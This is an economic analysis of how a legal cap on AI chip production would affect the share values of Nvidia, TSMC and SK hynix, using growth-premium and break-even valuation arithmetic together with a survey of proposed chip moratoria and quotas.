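# Would chipmakers' shareholders oppose a cap on AI chip output? Growth expectations in the share prices of Nvidia, TSMC and SK hynix

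## AI chip producers, output caps and what a share price contains

AI accelerators are chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures the processors, and SK hynix, a South Korean company, leads the market for the special memory that sits beside them. A share in one of these companies is a claim on this year's profit and on the profit from every chip the company will sell later.

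Some researchers who fear the consequences of very advanced AI want governments to limit how many accelerators the industry may make. Under such an output cap, producers would have fewer chips to sell than they had planned but could probably charge more for each one, so it is not obvious whether their shareholders would gain or lose. The answer matters politically because shareholders who expect to lose have a reason to fight the law.

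### How an accelerator gets made

Nvidia controls the architecture of its chips and the software used to program them, but it pays other companies to make the chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how a typical accelerator is made. TSMC may fabricate the processor (Nvidia's annual report also names Samsung as a manufacturer). SK hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. CoWoS, a packaging process that TSMC developed, then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai assemble the finished systems.

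Few companies can supply advanced AI chips or their main components. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's new AI computing capacity at about 80%. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives TSMC around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors in AI chips. It adds that most AI chips are made with a process that probably only two or three plants can run. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, lists three significant makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with SK hynix as the leading supplier to Nvidia. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes all the main parts of this industry as oligopolies, or markets with few sellers. A new competitor would need tens of billions of dollars for a factory, plus know-how that is very hard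 to copy.

Every accelerator needs a processor, some HBM and a place on a packaging line, so a law that removes one accelerator removes an order from each of the three companies. It would hurt some of them more than others. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Phones and ordinary computers use advanced dies too. TSMC could therefore offer some of its idle lines to other customers, while SK hynix would find hardly any other buyers for HBM and would have to make ordinary memory instead. Nvidia would have the fewest alternatives, because its main product is the accelerator itself. The 12% figure probably understates TSMC's exposure, since it is a share of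 dies rather than revenue, and *Measured from the feed* forecasts that it will rise considerably as AI chips move to a newer process.

### What an output cap would limit

An output cap is a binding legal limit on how many AI chips, or how much AI computing capacity, producers may make in a given period. The choice of unit matters to shareholders. If the law counts chips, Nvidia can still release a more powerful and more expensive chip each year, and it has a strong incentive to put more memory in each one, which would benefit SK hynix. Nvidia could not get around a limit on computing capacity this way.

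The strictest proposals would cap output at zero. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI computing hardware. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which argues for a halt to the most advanced AI. They reason that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and cite forecasts that the stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. A good part of the growth that safety researchers consider dangerous is future sales for the chipmakers whose shares investors hold.

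The same paper also mentions an output cap, with inspectors checking that a factory makes no more than a set number of chips. It rates the technology for these inspections as needing significant further effort, so a cap would be harder to verify than a shutdown, which can be carried out and proved without new technology.

Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, calls for a full halt to making and selling new accelerators for the data centres that train AI models. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a blog post from April 2026, goes further and proposes closing the factories, but it suggests that governments could buy the companies out. A buyout at the market price would cost shareholders nothing, even if the factories then closed. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose production quotas,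 along with licences, export controls and a registry of chips.

Other well-known plans would let chip production continue unless something goes wrong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and would track each new chip, but factories could keep making chips. *If Anyone Builds It* would ban all new AI chips only if monitoring and anti-smuggling efforts proved infeasible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would stop production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, and would stop it everywhere only "in the worst case".

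Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would require chip factories to register with the government and submit to inspections. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 defence of the plan on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions tradable production limits only for phones and laptops, and only if their output were on course to roughly double. The blogger guesses that the rules would raise AI chip prices by "a few percent". That increase would come from the cost of paperwork rather than from scarcity, and would be unlikely to change Nvidia's profits much.

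As of 5 December 2026, no country appears to have a cap on AI chip output in force. The proposals backed by politicians or large companies limit other things. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, lists a ban on superintelligent systems, a pause in advanced development until a new regulator is running, and export controls, but no ceiling on chip production. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, sets out five principles for legislation covering risk assessments, audits, resident evaluators and the speed at which AI companies improve their models. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported that President Trump had rejected even a slowdown, on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China.

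The numerical caps in American chip policy apply to sales rather than output. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that let most countries buy up to 50,000 advanced processors each, with no limit for 18 trusted nations, according to Mobile World Live's *US toughens up rules on AI chip exports*. The Trump administration repealed it that May, as Brookings notes in *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. In March 2026 officials were discussing a ceiling of 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). In November, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) described a new rule that lets the Commerce Secretary decide which buyers need extra safeguards.

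A sales cap takes away a customer, but the producer can offer the same chips to others, for whom they become no scarcer and may become cheaper. A limit on data centres is also a weak stand-in for an output cap, because buyers with nowhere to install accelerators would want fewer of them, and the price would tend to fall. On 25 March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to stop the building of large data centres, and congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) recorded no progress after that day. Only a limit on production restricts supply without reducing demand, and the case that producers might profit depends on both conditions.

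### The dispute

Sellers in an oligopoly would often earn more if they all agreed to produce less, but competition law forbids such agreements, and each seller is tempted to break them anyway. An output cap would impose that restraint by law and punish violators. If AI companies wanted more chips than the cap allowed, they would bid up the price, while the cost of making each chip would stay roughly the same. On this view, chipmakers should welcome a cap, or at least not mind it much.

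There is some evidence that buyers would pay more. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites reports from TSMC and the major HBM suppliers that demand for all the core inputs far exceeds supply in 2026, and that some customers are offering double the regular price to secure them. These offers don't establish what the average buyer would pay in the fifth year of a cap, but they make it hard to argue that prices have no room to rise.

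Chip producers might not all have the same interest in a cap on finished accelerators. The shortage IFP describes is a shortage of inputs, which favours TSMC and SK hynix and raises Nvidia's costs. A cap could reverse this. If the law allowed fewer accelerators than suppliers could equip, packaging lines and HBM would be plentiful, and Nvidia could press its suppliers for lower prices. The gain from scarcity would go to whoever held the right to produce. That might be Nvidia if the government gives permits to chip designers, or TSMC if it gives them to factories. If the government auctions the permits, most of the gain could go to the treasury.

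The opposing view is that a cap could leave shareholders worse off. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* takes the high price of Nvidia's shares, relative to its earnings, as a sign that investors expect sales to keep growing strongly. Investors who bought at that price paid partly for the expected profits from chips that Nvidia has not yet made, and a cap would stop it from making them. Higher margins on the remaining chips might not make up for the lost sales.

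People who favour strict limits tend to expect losses too. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty "would impose costs on industry and financial markets". Knaan Harpaz expects a severe market correction and probably a recession. He notes that companies with medium to high exposure to AI made up about $20 trillion of the American stock market in early 2026, much of it held in ordinary people's pensions and index funds. But both have in mind a halt to AI progress or to chip production. A cap that held output at its present level, or let it grow slowly, would be much milder, and one can't infer its effect from their warnings.

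### Margin, profit and the value of a share

Distinguishing three quantities resolves part of the disagreement. Margin is the profit on each dollar of sales, total profit is what the company earns in a year, and the company's value is what investors would pay today for all its future profits. A cap can raise margin and total profit while lowering the company's value.

An imaginary chipmaker sells a million chips a year at $10,000 each. Each chip costs $5,000 to make, so the company has sales of $10 billion and, ignoring tax, a profit of $5 billion, or 50 cents on each dollar of sales. It has a billion shares, so each share earns $5. Investors pay $150 for a share because they expect many years of growth.

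Market capitalisation is the share price times the number of shares, here $150 billion. The price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by yearly earnings per share, here 30. For a fast-growing company, last year's profit and next year's forecast give very different ratios, so it matters which year's earnings were used.

The cost of equity is the yearly return that investors require to hold a share, given its risks. Suppose it is 10%. If this company never grew and paid out its $5 a share every year forever, an investor would pay $50 for the share, since $5 is 10% of $50. That $50 is the no-growth value. The remaining $100 of the share price is the growth premium, which depends entirely on profits the company does not yet make. Analysts have to estimate the cost of equity, and the split changes with their estimate. At 8%, the no-growth value would be $62.50.

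Now suppose a law permanently freezes output at a million chips a year, and the price rises to $12,000. The margin rises to 58 cents per dollar of sales, and profit rises 40% to $7 billion. The managers could report the best year in the company's history. But if profit then stays at that level, a share that earns $7 a year is worth $70 to an investor who wants a 10% return. A shareholder whose share was worth $150 has lost more than half of that. To prevent the loss, yearly profit would have had to triple from its level before the cap.

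A tighter cap can reduce profit without reducing the margin. If the law allowed only 600,000 chips and the price were again $12,000, the margin would still be 58 cents of each dollar of sales, but profit would drop to $4.2 billion, less than before the cap.

This example depends heavily on the assumption that the price rises once and then stops. If demand grows every year while the number of chips stays fixed, the price may rise every year too, and profit can grow without any growth in volume. Some of the $100 would then remain. How much depends on how fast demand grows and how much AI companies can afford to pay, neither of which is set by the law.

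A growth premium can also be negative. When investors expect profits to fall from their present level, a share can trade below its no-growth value, say at $40 rather than $50 in the example. A cap that held profits at $5 a share would raise the value of that share to $50, but the same cap would lose $100 for an owner who had paid $150.

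## When a cap that raises profits still lowers the share price

The imaginary chipmaker's profit had to triple for its owners to lose nothing. We can calculate this from its share price, yearly earnings and cost of equity, and the same calculation works for any listed company.

### The break-even profit rise

Call the share price *P*, yearly earnings per share *E* and the cost of equity *r*. The no-growth value is then *E*/*r*, and the growth premium is the rest of the price:

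growth premium = *P* − *E*/*r*

Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani worked out this split in 1961, in *Dividend Policy, Growth, and the Valuation of Shares*. *Principles of Corporate Finance* (Brealey and colleagues, 2025), the standard textbook, calls the growth premium the "present value of growth opportunities".

Now suppose a law permanently freezes the number of chips, and profit moves once to a new level and stays there. The share is then worth the new profit divided by *r*. For that to be at least *P*, the new profit has to be at least *P* × *r*. As a rise from present earnings, this is

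break-even profit rise = *P* × *r* / *E* − 1

Suppose an invented firm earns 10 a share and trades at 200, with a cost of equity of 10%. Its no-growth value is 100, and so is its growth premium. Under a permanent freeze it would have to earn 20 a share to be worth 200, so the break-even profit rise is 100%. A cap that raised profit by 60%, to 16 a share, would cut the share price to 160.

Price-earnings ratios give the same result more quickly. *Franchise Value and the Growth Process* (Kogelman and Leibowitz, 1992) points out that a company with no valuable growth ahead of it has a price-earnings ratio of 1/*r*, which is 10 when the cost of equity is 10%. The invented firm has a ratio of 20. Investors are paying twice the no-growth price for each unit of earnings, so if the growth disappeared, earnings would have to double to keep the share price unchanged.

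Nike closed at $103.77 on 8 February 2024, when analysts expected it to earn $4.25 a share in its next financial year. With a cost of equity of 12%, Brealey and colleagues put its no-growth value at $35.42 a share, about a third of the price. A permanent freeze on the number of shoes Nike could sell would therefore have had to raise its profit by 193% to keep the share price from falling. For Essential Utilities, an American water and gas company, the textbook uses a price of $35, expected earnings of $2.12 a share and a cost of equity of 8%, so a similar freeze would have had to raise profit by only 32%. The required rise also depends on which year's earnings are used. Measured from the $3.43 a share that Nike had earned over the previous twelve months, it was 263%.

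The formula doesn't require a forecast of chip demand, because *P* already includes the market's forecast. The result is therefore only as reliable as the share price. Someone who thinks investors have been far too optimistic about AI would say that a cap removes growth that was never going to happen, and that shareholders would have lost the money eventually anyway. But shareholders would still see the loss on the day the law passed, and would probably blame the law.

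The cap would also hurt a shareholder who plans to sell within a year, even though the record profits come first and the missing growth comes later, because next year's buyer will pay only for the profits still to come. Brealey and colleagues use this argument against the general worry about short-term investors. They note that the average American share now changes hands after about 10 months, compared with five years in the 1970s, yet its price still depends on dividends that today's holder will never collect. In an efficient market, the price falls as soon as investors understand the cap.

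### A freeze that ends

A government might impose a cap for only five years. Suppose the invented firm's profit stays at 10 during the cap and then begins the growth it would have begun today. Its share will be worth 200 again when the cap ends, but the growth premium of 100 will arrive five years late. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that premium is worth 100/1.1<sup>5</sup>, or about 62, today, so the cap costs owners about 38 a share.

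Higher chip prices could make up for this. An extra 1 of profit a year for five years is worth 0.91 + 0.83 + 0.75 + 0.68 + 0.62 = 3.79 today. Dividing the loss of 37.9 by 3.79 gives 10, so the firm again needs an extra 10 a year, which means doubling its profit.

It may seem odd that a five-year freeze requires the same yearly rise as a permanent one. The growth premium is an asset worth 100 on which owners require 10% a year, so each year of delay costs them one year's return, which is 10. Five years of delay cost five such payments. In symbols, with *G* for the growth premium, a delay of *T* years costs

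*G* × (1 − 1/(1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>)

and an extra profit of *x* a year over the same period is worth

(*x*/*r*) × (1 − 1/(1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>)

The brackets are identical and cancel, leaving *x* = *r* × *G*. The length of the freeze still matters if the extra profit doesn't come. If profit stays at 10, the owners lose 9 a share from a one-year freeze, 38 from a five-year freeze and 100 from a permanent one.

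All of this assumes that the demand will still be there after five years, which it may not be. AI companies could learn to manage with fewer chips, or producers outside the reach of the law could take the market, and some of the growth would then be permanently lost. Alternatively, if buyers have been queuing and factories are ready when the cap ends, the firm might immediately reach the output it would have had without the cap. The table shows what these outcomes would mean for the invented firm. The top row assumes that its profit would otherwise have grown 5% a year, the steady rate that justifies a price of 200 if the firm pays out all its earnings.

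| After the five-year freeze | Loss per share if profit stays at 10 | Profit rise needed during the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Output jumps to where it would have been | 4 | 9% |
| Growth resumes, five years late | 38 | 100% |
| Half of the growth premium has gone for good | 69 | 182% |
| All of the growth premium has gone for good | 100 | 264% |

The bottom row is worse for owners than a permanent freeze in one respect, because they lose the same 100 but have only five years of high prices in which to earn it back. If the freeze lasted ten years and still destroyed all the growth, the required rise would be 163%, and it would keep falling towards 100% as the freeze got longer.

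The range from 9% to 264% is uncomfortably wide, and the result depends on how quickly a company catches up after the freeze, which nobody will know when the law passes. Catching up quickly seems hard for a manufacturer, because someone would have to build factories during the freeze, trusting a politician's promise to end it. It might be easier for a chip designer if its suppliers can switch production lines back from other products.

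### Changing one assumption at a time

The law could instead let the cap rise at a rate *c* each year, with profit growing at the same rate after its initial jump. The textbook's formula for a steadily growing company divides the first year's payout by the cost of equity minus the growth rate, so the break-even rise in profit becomes *P* × (*r* − *c*)/*E* − 1. If the cap on the invented firm rises 3% a year, its profit must initially rise by 40% to break even, rather than the 100% needed under a fixed cap. If the cap rises 5% a year, the firm breaks even without any initial rise in profit.

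The same arithmetic applies if output stays frozen and growing demand raises profit per chip by 3% a year. Each percentage point of permanent profit growth lowers the required rise by 20 percentage points for a company with a price-earnings ratio of 20, and by 40 for one with a ratio of 40.

Under a cap set below present output, the invented firm's total profit still has to double, but from fewer chips. If the law allows 60% of present output, each chip has to earn 3.33 times as much profit as before. Suppose half of the selling price is profit. The price of a chip would have to rise by 50% under a freeze at present output and by 117% under the cut. If every buyer permanently paid double, as some customers reportedly offer to do for scarce inputs, the increase would be more than enough for the freeze but not quite enough for the cut. These figures ignore the cost of factories, which a manufacturer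 bears whether or not they are running.

A cap can make shareholders richer mainly by restraining their company's rivals. A single seller could already make fewer chips if that would earn it more, so a cap below its preferred output can only lower its profit. Growing demand may push that profit above today's level, but in every future year the seller would have earned at least as much without the cap. Nvidia dominates its market, so it looks more like a single seller than SK hynix does. It could still gain from a cap if it has been holding prices down, say to discourage customers from designing their own chips, and the cap pushes it to charge more.

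A cap would also save money on expansion. The saving would be large for a manufacturer, which has to build factories, and small for a design firm that owns none. Subtracting this saving from the required profit rise would count most of it twice, because the no-growth value in the formula already assumes that the company pays out everything it earns and spends nothing on expansion.

Establishment Electronics, a company invented by Brealey and colleagues, earns $8.33 a share, pays out $5 and reinvests $3.33 at a return of 25%. Its cost of equity is 15% and its share price is $100. If it stopped growing, it could pay out the whole $8.33 each year, and the share would be worth $55.56. Under a permanent freeze, earnings would therefore have to rise by 80% to keep the share price at $100. That figure already includes the $3.33 a year that shareholders would receive once the company stopped reinvesting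 it, so subtracting the $3.33 from the required rise would count it twice.

The company makes an additional saving only if it can spend less on replacing equipment than it deducts from profit for wear and tear. If the invented firm could save 1 a share this way every year, the profit rise it needs would fall from 100% to 90%. A manufacturer with plenty of recently bought machinery might manage this for a while. A design firm spends mainly on research, which accountants generally deduct from profit straight away. If it cut research because of the cap, the resulting rise in reported profit would count towards the 100%.

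The cost of equity might change too. If investors came to see the firm as riskier and wanted a 12% return, the break-even rise in profit would go from 100% to 140%. If a legal limit on supply made profits steadier and investors accepted 8%, the break-even rise would fall to 60%. If profits became steadier but did not rise, the cost of equity would have to halve to 5% for shareholders to break even.

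Investors might be nervous partly because a government that creates scarcity profits may later impose a windfall tax on them. Counting such a tax as lost profit is clearer than including it in a higher discount rate. If the tax took half of all profit above the old level, the invented firm's profit before the tax would have to rise by 200% to leave it with the 100% rise it needs.

However, growth doesn't always benefit shareholders. In another of the textbook's examples, a company with a cost of equity of 10% and a share price of $100 invests $10 a share in a new project. If the project returns 20% a year, the price rises to $109.09. At 10% the price doesn't change, and at 5% it falls to $95.45, even though earnings have grown. Shareholders would therefore be better off if a law forbade the 5% project.

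A cap could benefit a company with a negative growth premium. Suppose a firm earns 10 a share and has a cost of equity of 10%, but trades at 80 because investors expect a glut. Every producer is building factories because each fears losing customers if it holds back, and prices will slump when all the factories open. A cap that stopped the building and kept profit at 10 would raise the share price to 100. The break-even profit rise is −20%, meaning that the share price would stay at 80 if profit fell to 8 under the cap.

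But a cap supports a low share price only if the price is low because investors expect too many AI chips. If they instead expect demand for AI chips to collapse, a cap wouldn't help, because a limit above what buyers want has no effect. If they expect a glut of ordinary memory, a cap would worsen the glut by sending more factory lines back to making it. The formula gives −20% in all three cases.

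### Why the announcement may hardly move the price

It would be convenient to skip the theory and simply watch what chip shares do when a politician proposes a cap. The trouble is that shares respond to changes in what investors expect. Before any law passes, the price is an average of the share's value with a cap and its value without one, weighted by how likely each outcome seems. When news arrives,

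price move = change in the cap's probability × (value with the cap − value without it)

Suppose a permanent freeze would raise the invented firm's profit by 40%, making the share worth 140 rather than 200. If a new bill lifts the chance of such a law from 2% to 5%, the price should fall by 0.03 × 60, or 1.80. A fall of less than 1% would be hard to spot in an ordinary day's trading, even though the law itself would cost shareholders 30% of their money. We can't tell from a small fall alone whether investors doubt the bill will pass, think the cap is harmless, or had already heard about it.

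Economists usually measure the effect of news with an event study, which compares a share's return with the return they would have expected without the news. Langer and Lemoine (2019) warn that this method misses any part of the effect that investors had already anticipated. They use the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price, to estimate how likely investors thought an event was. They estimate that investors gave the outcome of the 2016 American election only a 10% chance, so the market's reaction should have shown about nine-tenths of the outcome's full effect.

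Langer and Lemoine's other example, OPEC, is closer to a chip cap. The oil exporters' organisation meets to decide how much its members will produce, and most of its meetings don't move oil markets. Langer and Lemoine find that this is partly because traders have a good idea of the outcome beforehand, so the lack of movement doesn't show that oil supply is unimportant.

Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets can Save Event Studies*, point out that an event study's result also depends on how long a period the researcher looks at and what else happens during it. This would be a particular problem for a chip cap, because a government might adopt one after a frightening AI accident or as part of a treaty with China, and either event could move chip shares a long way without any cap. The three economists suggest using prediction markets, where people trade contracts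 that pay out if an event occurs. If the price of such a contract implied that the chance of a cap had risen from 5% to 15%, and chip shares fell 3% on the same news, the implied effect of moving from no chance of a cap to certainty would be a fall of about 30%. But this calculation also multiplies any unrelated movement in the shares by ten.

The break-even formula is also slightly off if investors think a cap might pass. If they see a 10% chance of a cap that would cut the invented firm's value to 140, today's price of 200 already reflects some of that loss, and the firm would be worth about 207 without the risk. For shareholders to do as well as if nobody had proposed a cap, profit would have to rise by 107%. The correction is tiny while caps remain a fringe idea, but it would grow if one came close to passing.

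### Would later shareholders defend the cap?

Shareholders who lose money on the day a cap passes can sell, and the buyers will pay a price that already reflects the cap. A government may therefore have to overcome shareholders' opposition only once.

Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, describes something similar. He asks why many government programmes that seem designed to enrich an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else. He argues that the gains went to whoever was in the industry at the start. The price of entry then rose until newcomers earned only a normal return, but they would still lose heavily if the programme ended. Carden and Moore (2025), in *The transitional gains trap*, say the theory explains why people fight to keep privileges that earn them only the competitive rate.

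Offsetting Behaviour's *No transitional gains traps* (2012), a blog post on Canadian dairy quotas, explains the mechanism. A farmer who receives a quota for free can sell it at a price that reflects all the future profits from restricted supply, then leave with the money. The buyer, who may have borrowed to pay for the quota, earns an ordinary return and could go bankrupt if the government abolished the scheme. New York's taxi medallions, the permits that cabs need to operate, work the same way.

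It is less clear that chip shares would. In the invented example, the cap raised the firm's profit to 14 and cut its share price to 140. A new shareholder who pays 140 and receives 14 a year gets the required 10%, so she has no reason to resent the cap. But if lifting it would let the firm grow again and return the share price to 200, she would gain 60, so she should support repeal just as the previous owner did. Selling the shares ends the original owner's grievance but passes the financial interest in repeal to the buyer.

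Shareholders would be caught in the trap only if repeal pushed the share price below 140. That could happen if the firm had lost its growth prospects during the cap, so that repeal brought back competition and low prices but not rapid growth. It could also happen at a company that had gained from the cap, such as one it had saved from a glut, but shareholders there might have favoured the law from the beginning. A taxi medallion is a much simpler case because it is worth nothing without the restriction, whereas a chipmaker would still have a business without the cap.

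The trap would fit a chip cap more closely if the government issued tradable permits. *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe, 2019) describes the value of a privilege as ending up in the asset needed to receive it, which here would be the permit. If the right to make one chip a year added $2,000 to annual profit, a company with a 10% cost of equity would pay up to $20,000 for that right, and would lose that $20,000 if the cap ended. A company that had bought many permits might well defend the cap, even though the cap had earlier halved its share price.

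A government could prevent this by auctioning permits for one year at a time, so that nobody owned a lasting privilege. But the scarcity profit would then go to the treasury, leaving shareholders with little to make up for the lost growth, so they would oppose such a cap more strongly at the start. Free permanent permits would reduce this early opposition but give their holders a reason to resist repeal.

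Raising the limit later could be just as difficult. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, argues that New York could no longer deregulate its cabs without wiping out drivers' savings. He doubts that a gradual phase-out would work, since few people would want to buy an asset certain to lose value. Dublin partly solved this problem by giving new taxi licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers. A government that wanted more AI chips could likewise give the extra permits to existing holders, to offset part of their losses on the old ones. Permits with a fixed end date might also reduce the problem, because buyers would pay only for the years remaining.

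The economist Donald Wittman objects that if a restriction wastes money, the people who gain from ending it should be able to pay off those who lose. The blog Offsetting Behaviour sketches such a buyout for dairy farmers, which would scrap the quotas and import tariffs and fund compensation with a temporary tax on dairy products. Milk would still be cheaper than before. The blogger says this hasn't happened because voters dislike a visible tax and a visible payment, even when a hidden subsidy costs them more. Commenters added that farmers might take the money and later lobby to get their protection back, though the blogger thought the quotas would be hard to restore.

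A payment to shareholders at the start of a chip cap would face the same difficulty. For the invented firm, 60 a share would cover the loss. But a government would have to explain why it was paying a large sum to the owners of some of the world's most valuable companies, and voters would be much more likely to accept free permits.

Investors who buy into a restriction late can also do well, as some buyers of New York taxi medallions did. The Manhattan Institute reports that medallions rose in value by more than 2,700% between 1975 and 2013, compared with 1,675% for the Dow Jones index of American shares. Demand for rides kept growing while the number of cabs hardly did, and earlier buyers had evidently not paid for all of the scarcity to come. Ride-hailing apps later destroyed much of that value. If demand for AI chips grew in the same way under a cap, investors would come to expect chip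 prices to keep rising, and the capped companies' shares would carry a growth premium too. Someone who had paid that premium could lose money if the cap were loosened, even if the company would have been worth more all along without a cap.

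## What share prices imply for Nvidia, TSMC and SK hynix

At Nvidia's share price in early October 2026, a permanent freeze on its output would have had to raise its yearly profit by about 125% for shareholders to lose nothing. At the early December price, the freeze would have had to raise profit by about 29%. Both figures use the same earnings, so the difference comes entirely from a 43% fall in the share price. SK hynix shares were cheaper still relative to expected profit. At their late October price, they would have been worth what investors paid even if profit had settled about two thirds below the 2027 forecast.

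### Choosing the inputs

Of the formula's three inputs, only the share price is a plain fact.

To estimate the cost of equity, analysts usually start with the yield on long-term government bonds and add a premium for the extra risk of owning the share. The ten-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.02% on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). At a cost of equity of 8%, Nvidia's shareholders would earn only about three percentage points a year more than holders of that bond, which seems low for taking far more risk. At 12% they would earn about seven points more. The calculations below use 10% unless another rate is given.

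Steady growth in capped profits has the same effect on the formula as a lower cost of equity. The 8% column in the table therefore also applies to an investor who wants a 10% return and expects profits under the cap to grow by 2% a year, roughly in line with inflation.

Each row of the table uses either earnings from the latest quarter multiplied by four (run-rate earnings) or a forecast of next year's earnings. The TSMC rows use round-number prices for its US-traded shares instead of market quotes.

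| Price and date | Yearly earnings | Growth premium as a share of the price, at 10% | Break-even profit rise at 8% | At 10% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, $243.37, October 2026 peak | $10.80 (run-rate) | 56% | 80% | 125% | 170% |
| Nvidia, about $139, early December 2026 | $10.80 (run-rate) | 22% | 3% | 29% | 54% |
| Nvidia, about $139, early December 2026 | about $15 (next year) | −8% | −26% | −7% | 11% |
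| SK hynix, 2,080.4 trillion won for the whole company, 22 June 2026 | about 190 trillion won (run-rate, adjusted) | 9% | −12% | 10% | 32% |
| SK hynix, 3.1 times forecast earnings, 28 October 2026 | 2027 forecast | −223% | −75% | −69% | −63% |
| TSMC, if the share costs $200 | $18.40 (run-rate) | 8% | −13% | 9% | 30% |
| TSMC, if the share costs $300 | $18.40 (run-rate) | 39% | 30% | 63% | 96% |
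| TSMC, if the share costs $400 | $18.40 (run-rate) | 54% | 74% | 117% | 161% |

### Nvidia in October and December

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, slightly more than double that of a year earlier. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. After research and other running costs, its operating profit was $77.5 billion, and after tax and other items it earned $65.3 billion, or $2.70 a share. Nvidia has delayed formally filing these results because of weaknesses in its internal controls. But an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) reads the company's notice to regulators as ruling out a misstatement.

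Four quarters like this one would bring in $10.80 a share. At a cost of equity of 10%, that makes the no-growth value $108.

The German article *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch* (2026) gives Nvidia's record share price as $243.37, reached in early October. More than half of that, $135, was growth premium. Nvidia has about 24.2 billion shares, so investors were valuing its future growth at roughly $3.3 trillion. If anything, this understates the premium, because investors had then seen only the previous quarter's earnings of $2.46 a share. Based on those earnings, the break-even profit rise was 147%.

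According to the same article's headline, the share price in early December was 43% below its record, which implies a price of about $139. The growth premium was then $31 a share, or $750 billion in total. A permanent freeze that kept profits at their existing level would have cost shareholders more than four times as much in October as in December.

The December figures are sensitive to small changes in the share price. Nvidia fell 7.8% on 4 December, and a fall of that size lowers the break-even rise by about ten percentage points.

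#### What the break-even rise means for chip prices

If Nvidia sold the same number of products at the same cost and paid the same share of its profit in tax, it could raise profit only by charging buyers more. A 125% rise in profit would require another $97 billion of operating profit on quarterly sales of $115.8 billion, so prices would have to rise by 84%. A 29% rise in profit would require a 19% price increase. If Nvidia raised prices only on data centre products, which bring in $107.6 billion of the quarterly sales, the increases would be about 90% and 21%.

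A price rise of 19% seems achievable for a product in short supply. A rise of 84% is harder to judge, because the reported offers of double the usual price are for inputs, which make up only part of an accelerator's cost. Nvidia's direct costs were about $29 billion in the quarter. If all its suppliers doubled their prices and Nvidia kept its own prices the same, its operating profit would fall by 38%.

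If the law allowed only 60% of the present volume and running costs stayed the same, Nvidia would have to raise its chip prices by 82% to spare shareholders a loss at the December share price. At the October share price, a freeze at the present volume would have required about the same increase, and the cut to 60% would have required almost tripling chip prices.

### Which year's profit the cap preserves

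On 20 November 2026, Nvidia's shares closed at 15 times the earnings of the previous four quarters, the lowest ratio since at least 2014, according to *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings* (Phillips, 2026). *NVIDIA* (Dark Nakano, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter, gives the closing price as $125.53 and the ratio to forecast earnings as about 8.4. The ratio to run-rate earnings was 11.6. The break-even profit rise that day was therefore 50% on the previous four quarters' earnings, 16% on run-rate earnings and −16% on forecast earnings.

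All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. If a cap froze output at the past year's average level, Nvidia's profit would have to rise 50% above what it earned that year for shareholders to avoid a loss. If the freeze began only after another year of growth, profit could fall 16% below the forecast level before shareholders lost anything.

CNBC reported on 20 November that Nvidia had projected revenue growth of 75% for fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028. If earnings grow at the same rate from the last four quarters' total of about $8.40 a share, they will reach $14.70. Dark Nakano's ratio implies about $14.90. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since analysts will have taken Nvidia's projection into account, but about $15 a share is a reasonable figure for next year's earnings. That may be too low, because earnings for the current fiscal year should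 be well above those of the last four quarters.

With earnings of $15 a share, the no-growth value is $150, slightly more than the early December price, so the growth premium is now slightly negative. Investors seem to have expected one more very good year, followed by profits falling by a little under 1% a year. The October peak price required the same $15 to grow by almost 4% a year forever. In December, either few shareholders were still paying for growth beyond 2027, or they were so unsure of it that they valued it at about zero on average.

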